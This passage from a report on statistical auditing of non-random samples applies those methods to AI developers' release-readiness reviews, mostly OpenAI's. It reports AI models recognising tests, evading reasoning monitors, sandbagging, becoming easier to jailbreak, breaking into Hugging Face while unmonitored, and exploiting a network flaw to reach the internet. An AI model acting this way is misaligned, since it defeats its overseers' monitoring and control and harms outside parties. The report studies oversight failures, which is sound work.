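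(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅₉) ≤ (1 − *q*)^59

If the average error probability of the unchecked approvals, *q*, were above 4.95%, the chance of a clean result would be below 5%. A clean result therefore gives 95% confidence that *q* is at most 4.95%.

The 4.95% limit is on the probability of a false clearance. At that probability, the 141 approvals would contain 7 false clearances on average, but the actual number could be higher. The limit on the count from the random sample, at most 8 of the 200, also applies here. In the worst case that the assumption allows, all 200 approvals are equally risky. The errors then fall on the files at random, which has the same effect as drawing the files at random.

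The assumption has to be about probabilities. If we assumed that the *actual* error rate among the unchecked approvals was no higher than among the checked ones, finding no errors in the sample would prove all 200 correct, even if the reviewer had checked only one.

Errors in the approvals also need to be independent. Suppose that all 59 checked approvals relied on one drawing, which had a 30% chance of being wrong, and that each unchecked approval also had a 30% chance of being wrong. The assumption about risk would hold, but the sample would still contain no errors 70% of the time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes one way to handle doubts about independence. The assessor states how confident they are that test results are independent or correlated, and the method finds the prior that fits these beliefs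 and gives the least confidence in the software.

Manski and Molinari had a good argument for a similar assumption, *testing monotonicity*, that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people. People usually needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so this was probably true. The assumption narrowed the range for the infection rate in Illinois on 6 April 2020 to between 0.1% and 51.7%. The upper limit stayed high because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that with this allowance no data could bring the upper limit below 40%. He started from the test's sensitivity instead, an approach that doesn't restrict the infection rate in advance. Reviewers should likewise start from their re-check sensitivity.

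For safety approvals, the best support for the risk-first assumption would be an earlier batch in which someone also rechecked the low-ranked items and found fewer errors in them. Written selection criteria also help if they are based on the likelihood of error. The NRC's ranking at Vogtle would not qualify, because it gave so much weight to the consequences of a fault.

### When wrong approvals are less likely to be picked

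A reviewer may pick wrong approvals less often than right ones, perhaps because messy files take longer to read. The *under-selection factor*, *k*, limits how strong this tendency can be. If a fraction *p* of the approvals is wrong, each pick finds a wrong one with probability at least *p*/*k*. For random selection, *k* is 1. If *k* is 2, wrong approvals may be half as common in the selection as among all the approvals.

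If the picks are independent, the chance that *n* of them find nothing is at most

(1 − *p*/*k*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the limit

*p* = *k*(1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))

For 59 picks, the part in brackets is 4.95%, and *k* multiplies it.

| *k* | Limit from the formula | Limit as a count on the list of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 18 |
| 5 | 24.8% | 49 |
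| 10 | 49.5% | 100 |
| 20 | 99.0% | 141 (no better than making no assumption) |

The formula assumes that the list is very long. The last column instead assumes that the reviewer picked each false clearance independently, with a probability of at least 29.5%/*k*, where 29.5% is the fraction of the list checked. Both versions are useless when *k* is above about 14, because they then give a weaker limit than 141, which requires no assumption.

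Both also require independent picks. If the reviewer pulls whole folders of approvals by the same engineer, the design effect from Byron applies. The formula's limit must also be divided by the re-check sensitivity, *s*. With *k* = 2 and *s* = 0.6, the result is 16.5%.

*Inference for Non-random Samples* (Copas and Li, 1997) similarly adds a parameter for the degree of non-randomness to standard statistical models and examines how conclusions change when that parameter moves slightly away from zero. The closest precedent for *k* is Stoye's factor, which compares the odds of getting tested for infected and uninfected people. He assumed that infected people were at least as likely to get tested, so his factor was 1 or more, while under-selection means a factor below 1. As the factor falls towards zero, which he calls "perfectly wrong targeting", his formula gives 70.5% for the 200 approvals,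 the limit without any assumption. But Stoye treats the share of positive tests as known exactly, so for any fixed factor above zero, a clean sample would imply that nothing is wrong anywhere, whereas the formula for *k* allows for luck in the picks.

To estimate *k*, an organisation needs a set of false clearances that it found without relying on the reviewer's selection. Suppose it once rechecked a whole batch and found 40 false clearances. The reviewer's usual method had picked 29.5% of the batch but only 6 of the 40 false clearances, or 15%, which gives an estimate for *k* of about 2. With so few cases, the lower 95% limit on the 15% is 6.7%, so *k* could be as high as 4.4. The limit on the error rate would then be about 22%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. The organisation could also plant known false clearances in the files and count how many the reviewer picks, much as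 laboratories seeded slides to measure *s*.

No such estimate is safe if the person choosing the files knows which approvals are wrong and wants to hide them. In that case, *k* has no upper limit, whatever happened in earlier batches.

### Software tests that don't match real use

Engineers who test safety software have a similar problem. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, testers ran the reactor's computerized shutdown system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The international standard IEC 61508 allows testers to calculate such a claim from test results under several conditions, including that the tests follow the same distribution as real demands on the system. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out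 what testers can claim when the distributions differ.

They divide the demands into classes. Suppose class *i* makes up a share *a*ᵢ of real demands, passes all *n*ᵢ of its tests, and has an unknown failure probability *q*ᵢ. The chance of seeing no failures in any class is at most

exp(−(*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …))

For this to be at least 5%, the sum in the inner brackets can't exceed ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The system's failure probability in real use is *a*₁*q*₁ + *a*₂*q*₂ + …, and the worst case puts all the failures in the class where *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is largest. The 95% bound is therefore

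3 × (largest *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

If *N* is the total number of tests, this equals 3*S*/*N*, where *S* is the largest ratio of a class's share of real demands to its share of the tests. The under-selection bound is approximately 3*k*/*n*, so *S* has the same role as *k*. Testers can calculate *S* if they know how often each class occurs in use, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know what drove the selection has to assume a value for *k*.

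In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with six tests in the rarest class. If the tests match real use, the bound is about 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, *S* is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1% (4.0% by an exact calculation). An older formula, which sums over the classes instead of taking the worst one, gives 0.2%, which is far too low. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class lowers the valid bound to about 0.2%.

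The same method works for approvals. Suppose 50 of the 200 approvals concern high-hazard equipment, and the reviewer checked 40 of those but only 19 of the 150 routine ones. Routine approvals make up 75% of the list, so the bound is 3 × 0.75/19, or about 12%. Concentrating on high-hazard equipment more than doubles the bound for the whole list. This bound still assumes that, within each class, the reviewer's choice of which approvals to check was unrelated to which were wrong.

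If nobody checked any of the decisions in a class, all of them could be wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies this to certifying software. Its margin of error is the sum of a statistical part, which more tests reduce, and the share of inputs that neither tests nor logical analysis has resolved. Suppose that 20 of the 200 approvals concern work now buried in concrete. If a random sample of 59 from the other 180 contains no wrong approvals, there is 95% confidence that at most 7 of the 180 are wrong. The limit for the whole list is 27, because all 20 buried items could be wrong too. Checking more of the accessible work could never bring that limit below 20.

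### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting uses the same classes to correct an estimate. The analyst gives each class a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests this for AI systems whose existing test cases don't follow the expected pattern of use.

Suppose the reviewer had found 4 errors among the 40 high-hazard approvals and none among the 19 routine ones. The raw error rate is 4/59, or 6.8%. But high-hazard approvals are only a quarter of the list, so the reweighted rate is a quarter of their 10% error rate, or 2.5%. If the reviewer finds no errors, reweighting changes nothing, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. Measuring the uncertainty then requires a bound like Bishop and Povyakalo's.

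Reweighting fails if selection depends on something that nobody recorded. Suppose the night shift issued 75 of the 150 routine approvals and got 15 of them wrong, while every other approval was correct. The reviewer works days and checks only approvals whose issuers are around to answer questions. The sample therefore contains none of the 15 false clearances, and weighting by hazard doesn't help. If the files recorded the shift, the reviewer would at least see that 75 approvals came from a group with no checks.

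Analysts can test reweighting by adding more characteristics, such as the engineer or the deadline, and seeing whether the estimate changes. A stable estimate is only mildly reassuring, because an important characteristic may still be missing. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates a range of estimates under minimal assumptions about how the sample was selected, then narrows the range using known facts about the population, such as response rates. Comparing a reweighted estimate with a full recheck of an earlier batch would provide stronger evidence than either method can from the sample alone.

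### How strongly is selection related to error?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an estimate from any sample, random or not. Score each approval 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

sample error rate − true error rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction checked, *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole list, and *ρ*, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between being checked and being wrong. (This *ρ* differs from the one that measured how alike an inspector's results were at Byron.) The formula is pure algebra and assumes only that the recorded scores are right.

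When the reviewer checks 59 of 200 approvals, the square root is 1.55. If 20 of the 200 are wrong but the sample contains no errors, *σ* is 0.3 and the sample understates the error rate by 10 percentage points, so *ρ* is −0.22. In a random sample of 200 approvals, *ρ* is typically about 0.07 in either direction. If 141 approvals are wrong, *ρ* reaches −1, meaning that the reviewer checked exactly the approvals that were right.

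A limit on *ρ* therefore limits the number of errors. A clean sample allows at most 4 false clearances if *ρ* is no stronger than −0.1, and at most 17 if *ρ* is no stronger than −0.2. These figures have no confidence level because the limit on *ρ* already covers any bad luck in the selection.

On longer lists, the same correlation means more undetected errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 5,900 of 20,000 approvals, the same fraction as before, and finds none wrong. If the selection was random, at most 8 of the 20,000 are wrong, at 95% confidence. But if *ρ* is −0.05, about 119 are wrong. On the list of 200, that correlation would mean about one wrong approval.

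Meng's main example is a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a *ρ* of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, an estimate of his support based on replies from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because the sample contains only selected items. Meng could calculate it because the true result was known after the election, and he suggests using past values as a guide for later surveys. Brick (2014) notes that non-random samples have often done well in election polling, but that the evidence in other fields is less clear. Pollsters can measure their error after every election, but an organisation seldom finds out how many of its approvals were wrong, so it would have to recheck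 a complete batch now and then to calculate its own *ρ*.

### Design-based and model-based inference

Statisticians have long disagreed about what a confidence claim needs. In *design-based* inference, each approval is simply right or wrong, and the only randomness is in which approvals are drawn for the sample. In *model-based* inference, the analyst takes the sample as given and uses a model that treats the errors as random. The ordinary acceptance-sampling bound is design-based, while the risk-first bound and PNNL's Bayesian model for anthrax are model-based. Kempthorne and Samaniego took a design-based position at Diablo Canyon, while Edison relied on a model at Byron when it treated its inspectors as homogeneous.

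Richard Royall, a leading advocate of the model-based view, argued from 1970 onwards that a deliberately chosen sample can be better than a random one if the model is right. But the model may be wrong in a way that the sample can't reveal. *On the Validity of Inferences from Non‐Random Samples* (Smith, 1983) examines when an analyst who uses a model can ignore how the sample was selected. Random sampling meets the conditions, so it is useful whether or not the analyst relies on a model. Other methods can meet them if selection depends only on characteristics that the analyst has recorded and included in the model. Sugden and Smith (1984) also suggest that balanced samples, which match the population on known characteristics, may be better for some purposes.

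For safety approvals, the design-based view is stronger whenever the party making the claim also chose the sample and supplied the model, because a random draw doesn't rely on that party's account of where the errors are. But auditors still need a model for work that they can't access and for errors that the second examination misses.

### What a report could say

Hirschauer, Gruener and colleagues explain that ordinary confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. A report on a judgement sample therefore shouldn't give one without stating the assumption that replaces random selection. It should also state how wrong that assumption could be before the conclusion fails. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) recommends this for causal claims and measures violations by the share of the population for which an assumption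 may fail.

The same idea applies to the risk-first bound. Each unchecked approval for which the assumption may fail could be wrong, so each raises the limit of 8 by one. We could therefore still claim that at most 10 of the 200 are wrong with two exceptions, but not with three. With the under-selection factor, we can claim that at most 10% are wrong until *k* is just over 2.

The wording below applies to the 59 clean checks and assumes that the re-check catches every error. If the reviewer misses some errors, the report should state the reviewer's estimated sensitivity and adjust the confidence limits to account for it.

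| Basis | Wording |
|---|---|
| No assumption | "The organisation chose 59 of its 200 approvals for us to recheck, and we found none wrong. We make no claim about the other 141." |
| Riskiest first | "We rechecked the 59 approvals we thought most likely to be wrong and found no errors. If none of the others was more likely to be wrong, and errors occur independently, we have 95% confidence that at most 8 of the 200 are wrong. In last year's batch, a full recheck supported our ranking." |
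| Limited under-selection | "We chose 59 approvals by judgement and found no errors. If our method picks wrong approvals at no less than half the rate of random selection, we have 95% confidence that at most 10% are wrong. If it could be as low as a fifth, the limit is 25%. We base the first figure on the following evidence." |
| Recorded classes | "We rechecked 40 of 50 high-hazard approvals and 19 of 150 routine ones, and found no errors. If our choice within each group was unrelated to error, we have 95% confidence that at most 12% of all approvals are wrong." |
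| Random selection | "We drew 59 approvals at random from the complete list of 200 and found no errors. We have 95% confidence that at most 8 of the 200 are wrong. Our record of the draw is available for inspection." |

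## How AI developers decide that a system is ready for release

Before deploying a new system to its own staff or the public, an AI developer carries out a *release-readiness review* to decide whether the system is safe enough. To audit these reviews, an outsider needs to know what the reviewers decide, how many decisions they make and what records they keep. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published its rules for these reviews in some detail.

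### OpenAI's review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

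Staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

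If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

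To recommend release, the group must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Like the "reasonable assurance" that the NRC wanted for nuclear plants, this standard is not defined numerically.

Some releases never reach the group. The framework covers a release only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. If staff have already found a model to be below High, a smaller version derived from it doesn't ordinarily need extra safety measures. Deciding that a release needs no review is itself a determination and can be a false clearance, which an auditor who samples only reviewed releases will never find.

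OpenAI has changed the process since 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted its newest systems. In November, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds but had added other requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, deployment to employees, and deployment to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't assume that the group examined all of them.

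The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### The decisions behind GPT-6.2

A *system card* is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Together, those findings and OpenAI's published process give a rough list of the decisions that the release required.

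| Determination | Number for the two models | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level in each of the three categories | 6 | Both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry; Astra High in self-improvement, Sol below High |
| Ready for employees to use | 2 | Employees used both models |
| Safeguards sufficient in each category where the model crossed a threshold | 5 | OpenAI applied its "strongest safeguards yet" |
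| Ready for release to outsiders | 2 | OpenAI released both |

This makes 15 determinations, but the number is approximate because OpenAI may have settled several in one meeting or divided some into smaller decisions.

Only four of the six capability findings could be false clearances. OpenAI placed both models at the highest level for cybersecurity, so it couldn't have underrated them there. The other four findings each imply that a model was below some threshold. If OpenAI was wrong about one of those, it may have released the model with weaker safeguards than its own rules require.

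The evidence for these four findings is uneven. The system card has separate headings for tests of High and Critical biological capability. For self-improvement, it has a heading only for tests of High capability, although OpenAI may have relied on the same tests for both levels. Mowshowitz reports that the models did slightly worse than before on the High-level biological tests and made small net progress on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident.

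The card also reports that Astra showed more signs than an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. OpenAI's framework calls hiding ability *sandbagging*, and staff are instructed either to overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. An auditor who repeated the same tests could be misled in the same way, much as two screeners can miss the same abnormal smear.

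Before the release, staff found that the models had become easier to *jailbreak* (users could more easily get around their safety training), and OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse to do. An auditor would need records from both before and after the adjustment to see how much the review had caught.

### Wrong clearances and a refusal

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in Constantin's article that the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI had wrongly cleared the model to run without monitoring.

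The error came to light through the attack. According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Staff may never have recorded the original judgement as a decision, so it could be missing from any sampling frame.

OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on every model at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. But staff still have to judge how capable each model is, and a model they wrongly placed below Sol could again go unmonitored in training. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments with access to tools, which reduced this risk for models that its employees use.

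In another failure, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This time, OpenAI had wrongly treated the training environment as sealed. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of it. These attempts can find weaknesses, but like the targeted inspections at Vogtle, they don't provide an error rate.

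OpenAI's reviewers have also refused to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The refusal shows that the review can stop an important product, but it reveals little about how often the review misses a problem.

An auditor would have to define an error before looking for one. OpenAI first thought that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that the model did, as it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The first assessment was cautious, so it wasn't a false clearance. If the reviewers had instead declared the model below Critical on the same evidence, an auditor could call that a false clearance because the model was Critical, or a reasonable decision because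 the tests couldn't yet show it.

Error rates could differ greatly depending on whether auditors judge a decision by what they know later or by the evidence available at the time. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. The first measure would show how often the public was exposed to an unrecognised danger, and the second would show how well the reviewers did their job. Both are useful, but a report that mixes them would be hard to interpret.

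### How many decisions a year

Major model releases occur about every 110 days, or just over three times a year, according to an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's recent releases have come faster. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update on 7 October. Its news page, *Safety*, lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. The average gap between these releases was 25 days, which would mean about 15 releases a year if it continued. However, this autumn was unusually busy, and some people wouldn't count an update or a specialised version as a major release.

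At 15 determinations per release, three or so releases a year would produce about 50 determinations, and 15 releases would produce about 220. The higher figure is probably an overestimate because minor updates need fewer decisions. Both figures are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of inspections at Byron. The determinations are also closely related. Astra and Sol belong to the same generation, and if OpenAI used a faulty test for both, it could get several determinations wrong at once.

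Developers may make many more decisions about research. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that tracks research jobs and can stop them within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough. Each job also gets a unique ID. If OpenAI keeps these IDs, it has the beginnings of a sampling frame.

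Auditors could use that frame to check whether the safety case for a job covered what the job did. There are probably far fewer safety cases than jobs, since researchers could run many jobs under one case. The safety cases may also vary in quality. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

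### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has similar rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel reports in an earlier version of that policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published roadmaps and Risk Reports.

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed an Anthropic analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the underlying sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but it makes wrong responses harder to detect than they would be with access to the raw data. The NRC staff who read closure notices at Vogtle had the same problem.

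Google DeepMind combines automated tests with *red-teaming*, in which specialists deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company assesses advanced capabilities separately from harmful content. The agency Winsome Marketing quotes a passage, apparently from DeepMind's framework, that calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant critical capability level. As at OpenAI, somebody must decide whether the model has reached that level, and if they wrongly decide that it hasn't, there might be no safety case review.

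Twelve companies have published frameworks of this kind since a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are useful for comparing what companies have committed to do, but judging whether their release decisions were right requires evidence about those decisions.

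### What outsiders see

Developers choose most of the evidence the public sees. Under its framework, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for major releases, but it can summarise or redact them. It also decides when a release warrants outside testing. The GPT-6.2 card shows that a developer will sometimes publish unflattering results, but readers can't tell from it whether the company left out worse ones.

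Outside assessors are starting to get more access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can see versions of models saved during training, source code, test data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

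Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them.
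- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim covers everything the models have done in internal use, which is far more than six people can read. OpenAI will give Apollo the behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged, a targeted sample that may well include any attempts at subversion. But if Apollo finds none in that sample, the conclusion about everything else depends on how often the monitors miss an attempt. OpenAI has begun to test this. According to Kumari, it described in October running its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. The method resembles adding known abnormal slides to a pile of smears, and it will underestimate how often the monitors miss real attempts if the simulated ones are easier to spot.

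OpenAI has some control over what Apollo can publish. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing.

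Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The pilot instead gives each assessor the access its project needs. It also concentrates on training and internal use, so the assessors will examine some of the evidence behind release decisions, but their stated tasks do not include checking a year's decisions as a group.

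Lawsuits may reveal other cases. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Even if the figure is right, we can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many decisions OpenAI made, which of the incidents resulted from a wrong one, and how many wrong decisions have so far caused no incident.

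### What auditors would examine

Several recent proposals would give auditors a regular role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. The audits would cover whole companies, including how they make safety decisions and use models internally.

One proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors mostly assess particular systems and rely more on information from the company than at higher levels. The proposal regards this as the peak of current practice and recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could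 rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels are mainly about access, trust and breadth. In the executive summary, Brundage and colleagues set no sample size and no method for selecting past decisions, and both matter even when an auditor has perfect access. If a company picks five of its 50 release decisions and gives an auditor complete records of them, the auditor may understand those five very well but still can't put a statistical limit on the number of errors in the other 45.

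Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, because AI systems can change within days or weeks. That is sensible for a claim about a system in use, but a claim about past decisions lasts longer. If at most 8 of last year's 200 determinations were wrong when reviewers made them, a new model doesn't change that, though it does weaken the case for assuming that this year's decisions are equally good.

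Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit departments that report to the board, as banks and listed companies do. The auditors could examine models, the technical systems around them, or governance, which includes the rules for approving a release. Governance audits are the cheapest and cause the least delay, because auditors mostly read documents and interview staff.

An auditor can confirm that the right committee approved a release without learning whether the model was safe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then used. To find models that were wrongly cleared for release, auditors would have to reassess the technical evidence as well as the paperwork.

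Gomez and colleagues choose what to audit by risk, using a plan that the board approves. Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. With a major release every 110 days, even a yearly audit would come after several decisions had taken effect. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives only limited assurance. These schedules don't determine which individual decisions the auditors should examine, and choosing those by risk would again produce a targeted sample.

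Governments have started to ask for outside checks or better internal ones. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls, so an auditor could fulfil it by showing that the review process works well, without estimating how many decisions were wrong. The licensing board at Byron accepted that kind of evidence about inspectors.

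The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets companies decide who does the work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the European code and a Californian law on AI transparency (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks from developing, storing and using the company's most advanced models, as well as from deploying them. Auditors who looked only at public releases would therefore miss some important decisions, such as the one to leave a model unmonitored before the Hugging Face attack.

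OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide rules. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They do not specify who would enforce the limits. If companies adopted the idea, their determinations would be easier to compare because they would all use the same limits.

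The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An auditor would need that code, or an independent way to measure the models, to recheck whether a model had passed a limit.

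## When release reviews could be audited by sampling

An auditor could recheck a random sample of an AI developer's release decisions and make a claim about the rest. The strength of that claim would depend on how many decisions there are, what the developer has recorded about them, and whether the auditor can recognise a wrong one.

### Why whole releases are too few

Suppose a developer approves 20 releases in a year. An auditor picks *n* of them at random, re-examines the reviews and finds nothing wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that at most one of the 20 was a false clearance, the auditor has to rule out two. The sample misses both with probability

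(20 − *n*)(19 − *n*) / (20 × 19)

If two of the 20 determinations were false clearances, a random sample of 15 would miss both 5.3% of the time, and a sample of 16 would miss both 3.2% of the time. Claiming with 95% confidence that at most one was a false clearance therefore requires 16 checks, and claiming that none was requires 19. After that much work, the auditor may as well examine all 20. Three major releases a year might involve about 50 determinations, which is still too few for sampling to be useful, because the "at most one" claim would require 39 checks.

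Examining every release removes sampling error. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents, likewise uses an interval for a sampled population but an exact average for a finite set examined in full. But the auditor can still miss errors. An auditor who recognises 80% of false clearances would miss a single one 20% of the time and would miss both of two 4% of the time. Finding no false clearances in all 20 releases would then support the claim that at most one was wrong, but not the claim that none were.

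### Sampling 1,800 smaller decisions

In each release review, staff make many smaller decisions, such as whether a test ran as specified, whether a suspicious transcript is harmless, and whether a safeguard covers a particular kind of misuse. If each of the year's 20 reviews recorded 90 of these decisions (an invented figure), the list would have 1,800 entries, enough to sample.

Suppose the developer wants to claim that under 1% of them were wrong, meaning fewer than 18. If exactly 18 were wrong, a random sample of *n* would miss them all with probability

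C(1,782, *n*) / C(1,800, *n*)

If 18 of the 1,800 were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 5.04% with 274 random checks and 4.98% with 275. If the auditor finds no errors in 275 random checks, they can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 17 of the 1,800 were wrong.

A low error rate among sub-decisions doesn't show that most releases were safe if a single wrong sub-decision can make a release dangerous. The 17 errors could fall in 17 different releases, leaving only three of the 20 without an error. The auditor still has to examine each release as a whole.

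### What counts as an error

The auditor needs a written definition of error before drawing the sample, because otherwise the developer can argue afterwards that whatever the auditor found doesn't count. The definition should separate procedural errors from substantive ones. A *procedural error* is a breach of the developer's own rules, such as skipping a required test or raising a threshold after seeing the score. A *substantive error* is a false safety conclusion. Either can occur without the other. Staff might skip a required test and clear a model that is safe anyway, or follow every rule and still clear a dangerous model because nobody has yet discovered how to elicit the dangerous behavior.

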